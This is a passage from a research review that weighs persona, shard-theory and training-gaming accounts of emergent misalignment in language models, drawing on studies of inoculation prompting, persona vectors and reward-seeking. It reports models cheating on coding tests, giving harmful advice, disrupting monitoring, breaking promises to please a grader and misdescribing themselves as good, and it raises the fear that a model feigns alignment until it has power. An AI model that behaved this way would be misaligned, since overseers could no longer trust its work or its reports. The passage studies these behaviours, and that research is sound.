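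Dearnaley's list of characters could also have explained the opposite result, in which the model behaved well outside code. The Assistant might be a hacker, a spy, a disgruntled employee, a teacher preparing security exercises, or an internet troll who does it for fun. In ordinary conversation the hacker and the spy would keep up their cover, and the teacher would behave normally. Only the troll would be offensive about everything, and Dearnaley gave the troll a probability of at most about 20%, which left most of the probability to the other characters.

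Dearnaley also tested his reasoning on Claude. He described an assistant who repeatedly adds security holes to code and asked what might explain this, without mentioning the experiment. Claude listed several motives, including sabotage, resentment and a wish to test the user. Leaving out the experiment was a good idea because it separates the judgement about character from knowledge of the result. But his question stated that the holes were clearly not an accident, which ruled out the critic's main alternative before Claude answered.

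Dearnaley also asked Claude about somebody who keeps giving harmful advice, this time ruling out honest mistakes less firmly. Claude put incompetence first and called malice the least common explanation. Yet Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that training on bad advice made some models give misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Dearnaley concluded that bad advice should produce a mixture of malice and incompetence, while insecure code should produce malice with little incompetence. This fits OpenAI's measurements, in which its models trained on bad advice made up facts almost every time on the relevant test and the model trained on insecure code seldom did.

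This is one of his better arguments, because it concerns a difference between two data sets and doesn't depend on the unknown sizes of the parts. It still doesn't favour simulator theory by much, since anybody would expect a model trained on false advice to say more false things.

The theory has to be stretched furthest to explain another experiment by Evans's group, in which the examples of dangerous advice were labelled "Country: Singapore". Afterwards, somebody asked the model whether a command that deletes everything on a computer would make the computer faster. The model first gave a safe answer, then noted that the user was from Singapore, reasoned that such users might like destructive answers, and wrote a dangerous one. Dearnaley explained that the model needed some reason why the bad advice always went with Singapore, and he admitted that the reason it gave was strained. He could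 have given the same explanation if the model had written that it disliked Singaporeans, or had followed the label without giving any reason.

He thought that the "bad boy persona" in the reasoning of OpenAI's model provided at least ten bits of evidence for simulator theory, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. But he was comparing simulator theory with chance rather than with a rival theory. A shard theorist could say that training had strengthened a drive to be provocative, which the model then described in words it had learned from people. If the result had even a one in ten chance under that view, the evidence could favour simulator theory over it by at most 10 to 1.

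A commenter on the persona essay proposed an experiment that would remove much of this freedom. Researchers would first train a model on documents about two invented AI assistants. John likes football and Renaissance art, Sam likes basketball and Dutch painting, and both like going to the beach. The researchers would then train the model only to say that it likes the beach, and ask it about sport. Both characters fit that training equally well, so under the formula the odds between them shouldn't change. If 300 documents were about John and 100 about Sam, and the model's starting odds matched those numbers, it should name football about three times as often as basketball. The researchers would have set those odds before the test, so supporters of the persona account couldn't change them afterwards to fit the result.

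## Have persona accounts made predictions that were then tested?

Marks and colleagues hold that each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If so, a developer should be able to weaken the evidence of malice by requesting the bad behaviour during training. In October 2025, two teams published a training method that works this way. The method fits the persona account but is not a clear case of successful prediction, because both papers appeared four months before the account's formal statement and neither team presented the method as derived from the persona idea.

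### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting means adding an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leaving it out when people use the model. The training responses stay the same. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a harmless example. The researchers rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. Without an instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model still often answered new questions in capitals, but almost always in English.

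They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the examples in three training sets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, the cheating examples from *School of Reward Hacks*, and a new set in which the assistant states odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced the wider misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow habits. For example, a model trained on the cheating examples still cheated.

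In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the cheating itself. They trained a small Qwen model on solutions that pass the one visible test by printing the expected answer, and told it during training to write code that would fail on all other inputs. The trained model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it also solved more problems than before training. Every training example was a cheat, but the model could still learn from them how to write valid code. The method also reduced flattery, hostile forum replies, and reliance on a false rule about restaurant reviews that the researchers had built into the training data.

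Both teams tested only fine-tuning on examples, and neither paper mentions a hypothesis registered in advance. To use inoculation, developers also need to know which bad behaviour to name, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against flattery, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Inoculation also made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when asked to.

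### Where the idea came from

The method closely resembles the control experiment of February 2025, in which the user asks for insecure code for a class. Wichers and colleagues credit Betley and colleagues with already showing that inoculation prevents emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the class examples behaved much like their own inoculated models. A researcher could therefore have developed the method from the control without any view about characters.

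The persona idea may still have played some part. Betley and colleagues had suggested that the assistant's apparent intent matters, and Marks, who later co-wrote the persona essay, advised Wichers and colleagues. But neither paper used the idea to predict a result that other theories would not also predict.

Tan and colleagues suggested a persona explanation of their results, in which the model perceives malicious intent in the training examples and moves away from its helpful persona. They thought the instruction prevents this by accounting for the intent. They needed this explanation most for the training on odd tastes, because nothing in those examples is harmful. But a liking for bad recorder music is hardly evidence of malice, and the persona account would have explained the result at least as easily if the model had stayed well behaved.

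### A rival explanation

Both teams also proposed an explanation that doesn't involve characters. Training changes a model most when the model gave the training text a low probability. If the model gives the correct next word a probability *p*, training raises that word's score by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose a model would write a cheating line 1% of the time, but 90% of the time when told to cheat. The instruction then reduces 1 − *p* from 0.99 to 0.10, so training on that line changes the model much less.

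Wichers and colleagues inferred from this that the instructions that most strongly produce the bad behaviour in the original model should also inoculate best. When they tested this, the correlations were 0.57 for cheating in the Mixtral model, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for hostile replies and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. This is the closest thing in either paper to a prediction derived from a theory and then tested, but it came from the training-pressure explanation.

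The persona account makes much the same prediction. If an instruction would make nearly every character cheat, examples of cheating under that instruction don't show what kind of character the Assistant is. The correlations therefore support both explanations equally.

Other results might help decide between the persona and training-pressure explanations. None of the instructions made the small Qwen model cheat before training, but they still worked as inoculation, which is hard to explain by training pressure. That explanation could still be right if an instruction raised the chance of cheating from one in a million to one in a thousand, because the researchers counted cheats and would have missed that increase. But inoculation also works on Spanish and on restaurant reviews, which suggests that it doesn't depend on judgements about good and bad characters.

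Tan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they fixed the characters' traits beforehand. They taught a small Qwen model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, under the instruction "You are Alice" or "You are Bob". If the model drew on what it had learned about the characters, Bob's name should have kept it from picking up Spanish, and Alice's name should have kept it from picking up capitals. Bob's name worked about as well as a plain instruction to speak Spanish, but Alice's name had a much weaker effect than a plain instruction to use capitals. A character's name can therefore sometimes replace an instruction, but the persona account makes the stronger claim that a model infers an unnamed character from the training examples alone.

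### Misbehaviour that inoculation leaves behind

Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation with reinforcement learning. They trained Olmo 7B six times in the prompted setting, varying the ending of the instructions. In four runs, the ending asked the model to cheat, said cheating was okay, asked it not to cheat, or said cheating was misaligned. The other two runs used a neutral ending and no ending. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and it learned soonest when the instructions asked it to cheat.

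The persona account implies that a model should misbehave most widely after cheating against instructions. Golechha and colleagues found some differences between six versions of the prompt in how often the model framed a colleague or disrupted monitoring, but they call their results less clear than Anthropic's. They report that inoculation prompts produced the most misalignment, but they use that term for all six versions, so the statement doesn't settle whether the permissive instructions helped. They also ran each version only once, with a penalty for straying from the original model that they later found may suppress misalignment. They don't mention registering a hypothesis.

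Inoculated models can also seem better aligned than they are. Tan and colleagues were surprised to find that their insecure-code models became misaligned again under the instruction "You write secure code". In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans and Tan, examined this further by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and testing it under several others. The model gave misaligned answers even under some harmless instructions.

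A persona theorist can say that the Assistant is now good by default but plays a villain when something in the context resembles the training. Tan and colleagues had already suggested, without mentioning characters, that an inoculated model may learn to show the trait only when the context triggers it. Neither explanation predicted that an instruction to write *secure* code would be such a trigger.

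### Warning signs inside the model

Researchers can also look for a persona in the model's internal activity. The simplest method resembles the "Love" minus "Hate" calculation that Turner used for steering:

persona vector = average activity during harmful answers − average activity during harmless answers

The more a model's activity on new text points in this direction, the more it resembles the activity that accompanied harmful answers. In 2025 Runjin Chen and co-workers, a different team from the one that wrote *Alignment Forecasting*, built such vectors for several character traits. They also added the vector for a bad trait to the model's activity during training, so that training would push the model less towards that trait. In a summary of their own paper, Wichers and colleagues describe this as a variant of inoculation.

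OpenAI's researchers instead used individual features, including the one for toxic characters that became more active in the cheating GPT-4o. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. The paper also reports that raising the feature's activity strengthens emergent misalignment, while lowering it has the opposite effect, so the feature influences the behaviour as well as accompanying it.

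This makes the feature useful as a warning sign, especially as it can become more active before the misalignment score rises. But the increase appears only after the model has been trained, so a developer could not have used it to predict what the training would do. A forecast has to rely on what is available before training, such as the original model and the training examples.

A forecast supports the persona account only if it also does better than one that ignores personas. Costa and Vicente cite a 2026 study by Li and co-workers that provides a forecast of the second kind for comparison. Before any fine-tuning, Li's team measured how far each question lay from the centre of the training data, and this distance predicted how harmful the answers would be after fine-tuning. When they prompted a model to play an evil persona, distance and harmfulness were related differently. This counts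 against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to an evil persona.

### Distance from the default persona

Some habits that a model learns in one context spread to others, while some stay where the model learned them. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a model for metaphors about creatures when its instructions gave it a nerdy character, and a chatbot then mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a persona theory to predict which habits will spread, and they tested the prediction in October 2026.

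One proposal is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when it has no special instructions, and that its other roles partly depend on this persona. If developers train a habit in a context close to the default, the training should change the default persona, and the habit should spread to other roles. If they train it in a role far from the default, the habit should mostly stay in that role.

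For each of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, Zhao and colleagues ran the untrained model on 10,000 web texts and averaged its internal activity. They did the same without a system prompt to represent the default persona, and measured how far apart the two averages pointed:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model under each prompt for each of four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users about their sums, and cheating on coding tests. With two models, this made 120 training runs. For each run, they calculated how narrowly the habit had stayed in place:

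narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Greater distance went with greater narrowness. The correlation, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's abstract uses the word "similarity" instead of "distance", which would reverse the claim. A single correlation of 0.72 would account for about half of the variation in narrowness, and one of 0.59 for about a third. The researchers say that distance can be used to rank training contexts but not to give a calibrated estimate of how far a habit will spread.

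This is the most direct test of a persona theory so far, because the theory predicts the direction of the relationship and the distance comes from the untrained model. But the paper mentions no preregistration, and the measurement wasn't fully independent of the results. The researchers averaged over a band of middle layers in each model, and chose the band partly by checking which layers mattered in a model they had already trained to cheat.

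Their second experiment deliberately changed the distance. They first trained the model to respond to 8,000 web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would have under another prompt, then taught it to cheat under the playful mentor prompt.

| Whose answers the mentor learned to match | Distance from default | Narrowness of cheating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.0221 | 18.5 |
| The default assistant's | 0.0014 | −0.1 |
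| An amnesiac's | 0.0100 | 10.3 |
| An angel's | 0.0106 | 7.4 |
| A competitor's | 0.0137 | 11.6 |

Once the mentor behaved like the default assistant, cheating learned under the mentor's prompt was just as common under other prompts. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers themselves changed how much the mentor differed from the default assistant.

Even so, the result may have little to do with characters. If two prompts put a network into similar internal states, changing its behaviour under one should change its behaviour under the other, whatever those states represent. One of the study's prompts is a string of random symbols, which has a "persona vector" by this definition even though it doesn't describe a character. To separate the explanations, researchers could check whether distance from the default predicts the spread better than distance from each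 prompt used in the test.

The study also mostly measures something other than emergent misalignment. Narrowness measures whether cheating under one prompt spreads to another, not whether it leads to sabotage, so a model could score close to zero for narrowness and still do nothing worse than cheat.

### Keeping the default persona in place

Zhao and colleagues used their theory to design a training method that penalizes the model when its answers without a system prompt drift from those it gave before training. They tested the method on Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems, where the model could pass by writing its own empty test function. The table shows the results under the "expert programmer" prompt and with no system prompt.

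| Training | Cheating, programmer prompt | Cheating, no prompt | Correct, programmer prompt | Correct, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 38.0% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 41.8% | 45.4% | 43.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
| With an ordinary penalty for change | 0% | 0% | 40.7% | 42.0% |
| With the default-persona penalty | 0.2% | 0% | 44.2% | 45.1% |

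Inoculation did poorly here, and its effect varied a lot between runs. The inoculation instruction described the loophole in detail, which may have helped the model find it.

The new penalty nearly eliminated cheating and kept most of the gain in accuracy, but this is only weak evidence for the theory. An ordinary penalty for change, which developers had used for years without any theory of personas, also eliminated cheating, with some loss of accuracy. The persona theory also seemed to imply that cheating would continue under the programmer prompt, since the new penalty protects only the default persona. In the team's fine-tuning experiments, cheating did continue under the training prompt, but in reinforcement learning it disappeared. After seeing that result, the researchers suggested a sensible explanation, that the penalty had made the model less likely to try the cheat, which left little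 cheating for the reward to strengthen.

Another of their experiments does concern wider misalignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all under the system prompt "The session number is 849172." They then asked it questions unrelated to finance. Without the default-persona penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the session number and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 68.8% and 3.3%. The penalty therefore mostly confined the misalignment to one context without removing it, much as Dubiński and colleagues found with inoculation.

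### Predicting misbehaviour in a new domain

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that when a model learns to give dangerous medical advice, how often it does so can often predict how often it will give dangerous advice about home repairs. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, either to give unsafe advice or to agree with whatever the user believed. They varied how long and how strongly they trained the models, and measured the behaviour in the training domain and in others.

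The two rates roughly fit this formula:

Φ⁻¹(rate in new domain) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate in training domain)

The function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. The numbers *α* and *β* depend on the two domains, and researchers have to estimate them from models they have already trained. If *α* is −0.5 and *β* is 0.6, to take invented values, the formula gives these predictions:

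| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Predicted in the new domain |
|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 77% |

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the formula by estimating *α* and *β* from four of the models and predicting the rates for the fifth. They scored the predictions with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median *R*² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both, so the higher score for sycophancy probably reflects greater variation in its rates more than better predictions.

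Some predictions failed, with seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice scoring below zero. The formula did particularly badly when OLMo-3-7B was trained on dangerous sports advice and then asked about cooking, because the model's rates there varied little.

The predictions didn't use the fifth model's results in the new domain, so this is a real test, though the paper mentions no preregistration. But the formula needs the trained model's rate in its own domain, so a developer could use it to save some testing after training, but not to decide beforehand whether the training is safe. The forecasters in *Alignment Forecasting* had a harder task because they had to predict the results before anybody trained the model. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't study cheating.

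The straight line would follow if a single trait caused the behaviour in every domain. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer whenever some quantity *t*, plus normally distributed random noise, exceeds a threshold that depends on the domain. Then for each domain:

Φ⁻¹(rate) = (*t* − threshold) / size of the noise

Because *t* is the same in both domains, we can eliminate it from the two equations, which leaves a straight line. The algebra is the same whether *t* measures how malicious the Assistant has become, as a persona theorist could say, or only how much the training has changed the model.

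Researchers have found the same kind of line where personas are irrelevant. In 2021 Miller and co-workers found it in image classifiers, whose accuracy on familiar pictures predicts their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also found it after training a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and testing it on other texts and languages. The law therefore looks like a general fact about how learning transfers. Mukherjee and colleagues also define a persona as any consistent pattern of behaviour that somebody can describe briefly, so their title doesn't imply that there is a character inside the model.

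They did change the slope by varying which layers they trained. Training only the last three layers usually made unsafe advice spread less than training only the first three. When both versions gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the last-layer version's rate in other domains was typically 28 points lower. The persona account doesn't cover layers, so it gave no reason to expect this. Training depth had a similar effect on the question-answering model, so the effect isn't specific to misalignment.

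### Models that act badly and call themselves good

If one malicious character were behind a model's harmful answers, we might expect the model's answers about itself to come from the same character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples and asked each resulting model 350 sensitive questions, ten times each. They also showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one cautious and one harmful, and asked which it resembled more.

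| Training examples | Questions with at least one harmful answer | Chose the harmful description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The researchers call the last three "inverted-persona" models, because they behave badly while presenting themselves as good. In another test, each model had to choose whether it would be more likely to give one of its own answers or an invented alternative. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. The model trained on financial advice did roughly the opposite, choosing 99% of its very harmful answers.

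A persona theorist can reply that some villains lie about themselves. Dearnaley had already listed a hacker and a spy among the characters who might plant flaws in code. But this doesn't explain why the model trained on bad medical advice was candid and the one trained on bad legal advice was not. Both sets of examples show the assistant presenting harmful advice as help, so they seem to imply equally deceitful personas. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a persona will be. It is therefore compatible with either pattern, so neither supports it much.

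They suggest instead that some training data strengthen harmful behaviour more than they change what the model says about itself. Their preliminary look inside the models supports this, since the direction that tracks harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction that tracks self-description. This result doesn't refute the persona account, but it makes it harder to treat "the Assistant's character" as one thing that explains everything the model does.

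The difference between the two groups isn't absolute. The inverted-persona models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41 on a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original model. This fits Betley's early observation that his insecure-code model gave itself a low rating for alignment. The choice between two descriptions may also depend on their wording. But Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split between the same data sets, so the split isn't peculiar to one model. The paper mentions no registered hypothesis, and the researchers named the two groups only after they had found them.

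### Characters that blur together

Costa and Vicente suspected that harmful training both selects a worse character and damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and play each one consistently. They call this hypothesis persona-model collapse. To test it, they had four models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times.

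After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. For GPT-4o, 19% of answers were 0 or 5 before training, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as 1 divided by the average spread of a character's repeated answers. Consistency fell by 75% on average after insecure code, but by 60% after secure code, so ordinary fine-tuning caused most of the loss.

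The two kinds of training differed more clearly in the size of the swings. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o's answers to the same question in the same role differed by four or more points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after secure-code training and none before either. The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

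Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models with the original models playing toxic characters. In those roles, the original models gave low scores to caring for others and to fairness. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, gave high scores to nearly every moral concern, including those two. They didn't answer like the villains that the persona account says training has selected, at least not the ones in this test.

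The evidence from inside the model is weaker. After insecure-code training, Qwen3-235B's internal activity for different characters varied along fewer directions, but mainly in the final layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the secure-code version was only about half a percentage point.

Costa and Vicente mention no preregistration, which matters because they changed the set of models. An earlier version of their paper included DeepSeek-V3.1 and reported an average fall in consistency of 65%. They later replaced it with another Qwen model and reported an average fall of 75%. They had a good reason to drop DeepSeek, because the fine-tuned version answered most ordinary questions with code. But if they had registered their exclusion rule in advance, readers would not have to wonder whether the change of models affected the result.

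Costa and Vicente accept that selection and collapse could both happen in the same model. Marks and colleagues allow that a model may portray its character badly, so their account could also accommodate blurred characters. Costa and Vicente propose an experiment that could count against the persona account. Researchers would train a model on harmful examples while penalising any change in how it answers the questionnaire in other roles. If training works by selecting a worse character for the Assistant, the Assistant should still become misaligned while the tour guide and the other roles stay as they were.

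## How should credit be divided among the rival theories?

Nobody used a theory to predict the whole pattern of results before the experiments, but supporters of several theories correctly predicted parts of it. A single verdict on each theory would hide this, because a theory can accurately predict whether cheating spreads but poorly predict what the wider misbehaviour looks like.

In the table, "before" means somebody published the claim before an experiment had shown the effect, and "after" means the explanation followed the result.

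| Part of the finding | Simulator and persona accounts | Shard theory | Training-gaming account | Unpredictable generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That cheating spreads | Before, as one of several possibilities | Not at all, since a drive could be narrow or broad | Before | Before, but only as "something will go wrong" |
| How much it spreads | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
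| In what form | After, though the Waluigi effect came close | Before, but only that it would depend on context | Before for deception that raises the score, not at all for villainous answers | Before, but with alien motives rather than human villainy |
| In which models | After | Not at all | Before, that stronger models would be worse, which is only partly right | Not at all |
| What limits it | After, for permission | After, for rewarding good reasoning | Before for better scoring, not at all for permission | Not at all |

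The training-gaming account best predicted whether cheating would spread. In 2022, Cotra gave a reason why a few scoring mistakes could change a model's behaviour on every task. By contrast, Dearnaley's 2024 warning listed a psychopathic assistant as only one of several outcomes. The persona account explains the villainous answers and the effect of permitting the cheating better than its rivals do, but its supporters worked out both explanations after seeing the results.

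No theory's supporters said how often rewarded cheating would spread into wider misalignment, which a developer would most like to know when deciding whether to fix a flawed test. They have also done little to explain why some models resist the effect. Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers can't fully explain the variation between models. Commenters on Yudelson and Ivanov's post have suggested that Claude models play a more consistent character than others, so bad behaviour learned in one setting carries over to more settings. Another suggestion was that cheating spreads more in models that developers haven't trained to reason at length, though one participant had expected the opposite.

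### Working out the shares

Suppose we compare three of the accounts on two results: that cheating spreads into wider misalignment, and that permission to misbehave reduces the spread. We treat the accounts as equally probable at the start and make up a probability for each result under each account. For the second result, this is the probability given that cheating does spread.

| Account | Cheating spreads | Permission reduces the spread | Product | Share of credit |
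|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 43% |
| Training-gaming | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Unpredictable generalisation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 27% |

Each share is the product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.93. On the spread alone, training-gaming would lead with 41%, and the other two would have 29% each. The permission result puts the persona account ahead of training-gaming because it is twice as probable under the persona account, while the spread is only 1.4 times as probable under training-gaming. The shares of the persona account and unpredictable generalisation differ only because of the permission result.

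We chose these numbers after seeing the results, as would anyone filling in the table today. A supporter of the training-gaming account could argue that a model with permission to cheat doesn't have to mislead anyone, so the reward doesn't teach it to deceive. This reasonable argument might justify raising 0.4 to 0.7. Training-gaming would then lead with 43%, and the persona account would fall to 35%. We can't use Cotra's essay to settle which figure is right, because she discussed telling a model not to cheat but not giving it permission.

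The shares also depend on how we count the evidence. Inoculation prompting and the February 2025 control are very similar, so having both results adds little evidence about the persona account. If we counted them as independent and multiplied by the permission figures twice, that account's share would rise to 57%.

The evidence for the permission result is also stronger for fine-tuning on examples than for cheating learned through reward. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, Anthropic reduced the spread in three ways: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues got less clear results from inoculation, and Dubiński and colleagues showed that it can leave misbehaviour hidden in some contexts. An advocate who had assigned a probability of 0.8 to permission working under reinforcement learning would have one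 success and one doubtful case.

Published experiments may make rewarded cheating seem to spread into wider misalignment more often than it does. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several teams, some of them before Anthropic's paper, had tried to cause emergent misalignment by rewarding cheating and hadn't published because the attempts failed. If so, the theories only need to explain why cheating *sometimes* spreads. All three would have made that very likely, so it should hardly change how much credit each one gets.

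### Later evidence of reward-seeking

A model that seeks a high score and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the scoring rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be influencing them. The researchers didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour to what it infers the testers want.

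They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to break an explicit promise to finish. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tests, the models' preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

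Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. GPT-OSS 120B's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. Years earlier, supporters of the training-gaming account had expected reward to have this effect.

Yudelson and Ivanov also trained GPT-OSS 120B to cheat, and concluded that it had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. Both teams could be right, because they tested different things. Højmark and colleagues' documents described the grader's preferences to the model, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's model often had to find them out for itself and made little effort to do so. A model may favour a grader when it has information about the grader's preferences, but not search for that information when it is missing.

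If we add this result to the calculation and give it a probability of 0.8 under training-gaming and 0.5 under the other two accounts, training-gaming leads the persona account by 41% to 36%. The ranking can therefore change as easily with the results we include as with the probabilities we assign.

### When two theories are both right

Those shares treat the theories as rivals, but they could overlap if a model enacts a character that seeks reward. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes an example in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on documents about an AI that seeks reward in various ways, then trained it to show some of those habits. The model also began to show other habits from the documents that it hadn't been trained to show.

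In a case like this, the training-gaming account deserves credit for describing the goal, and the persona account for explaining how habits that share only a description came to appear together. This combination also fits the measurements by Højmark and colleagues, who define reward-seeking by whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does. Their test therefore can't show whether a character or something else in the model holds those beliefs. It also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect another goal.

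If we give the combined account the better figure for each of the original two results, 0.7 for the spread and 0.8 for permission, its product is 0.56, higher than either theory's alone. But the combined account makes more claims, so it should start with a lower probability. It would end up more probable than the persona account only if we had considered it at least 71% as probable as that account before seeing the results.

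Earlier versions of a theory also deserve a share of the credit, and Andreas, Janus and Joshi's team should get much of it for the persona idea. Marks and colleagues added a more exact statement of how training changes the Assistant, which others can now test.

### Useful theories and true ones

A theory with a poor record can still deserve research effort if it suggests experiments worth doing. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk write that their interest in personas motivated their work on inoculation prompting. The persona account may have helped people decide what to try, but that doesn't mean it predicted the method's success.

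Persona reasoning has influenced other research on training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) presents the persona selection model as a broader explanation of how emergent misalignment spreads. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) draws on another Anthropic finding, that emergent misalignment disappeared when researchers first gave the model documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character. The persona account would lead us to expect this. However, when Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 on documents presenting cheating as acceptable, cheating led to more misalignment. A persona theorist can reply that the documents didn't change what the model associated with cheating, but would need separate evidence for this.

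Their replication led Golechha and colleagues to suggest that cheating might spread more with larger models, more varied cheats, documents that associate cheating with evil, and training that gives the model a firmer character before it learns to cheat. They reasoned partly from the persona account that the model may move from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and that this is harder if it has little sense of who it is. They also thought that a model would simply memorise a few cheats, but would need a more general tendency to find many different ones.

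Three months later, Yudelson and Ivanov reported on models trained with more varied cheats and found less wider misalignment than the British team had. They had also expected variety to increase the spread. Afterwards, they considered the opposite argument, that a model with one trick may see itself as a cheat, while a model with many tricks just learns a set of techniques. They admit that this explanation is somewhat after the fact. The comparison is also a weak test of the suggestion, because they gave their models no description of the cheats beforehand. But it shows that researchers can use persona reasoning to design a good experiment without being able to predict the result.

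Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk defend persona research mainly for what it might achieve. Developers can't train a model in every situation it will meet, so they need a way to predict what it will do elsewhere. Rewarding good behaviour may not be enough, because a reward-seeking model can score as well as a well-meaning one. They also think that some bad outcomes are much worse than others, and that a powerful malicious AI could cause more suffering than an indifferent one.

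They call the research "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and say they aren't sure what else they could study now that would be more likely to carry over. The idea of a persona might not correspond to anything real in the model, though they doubt that this would undermine their main argument. Their reasoning for making the bet justifies funding experiments, but it isn't evidence that the persona account is true. A developer choosing how to train a model next month needs to know whether the account's predictions hold, and its past record matters more for that.

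### Will the persona account hold for much more capable systems?

Even a theory that explains current models might stop working for later ones. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes that the persona selection model is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Pre-training text contains no examples of how a real superintelligence behaves. If developers make a model superintelligent by rewarding it for solving programming and maths problems, it will have to extrapolate from the helpful character it learned earlier to situations that no person or fictional assistant has faced.

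People who became much more intelligent would also face new situations, but the essay's author argues that they would adjust their values through a different process from the model's. We don't learn what we care about by solving millions of maths problems for reward, so there is no reason to expect the model to end up with values that we would endorse after long reflection. The author thinks the values people would reach are so complicated that a slightly different process would miss them.

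One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superintelligent role model either, so critics should compare AI training with a specific alternative. Another doubted that a model would suddenly start working out how a superintelligence behaves. This commenter expected the motives that developers had already strengthened to persist, and worried more about a character that pretends to be good until it has power. That reply keeps the persona account but makes it less reassuring, since tests on weaker models might not reveal the pretence. A further suggestion was to aim for well-behaved AIs of roughly human ability that do safety research, and let them work on the harder problem.

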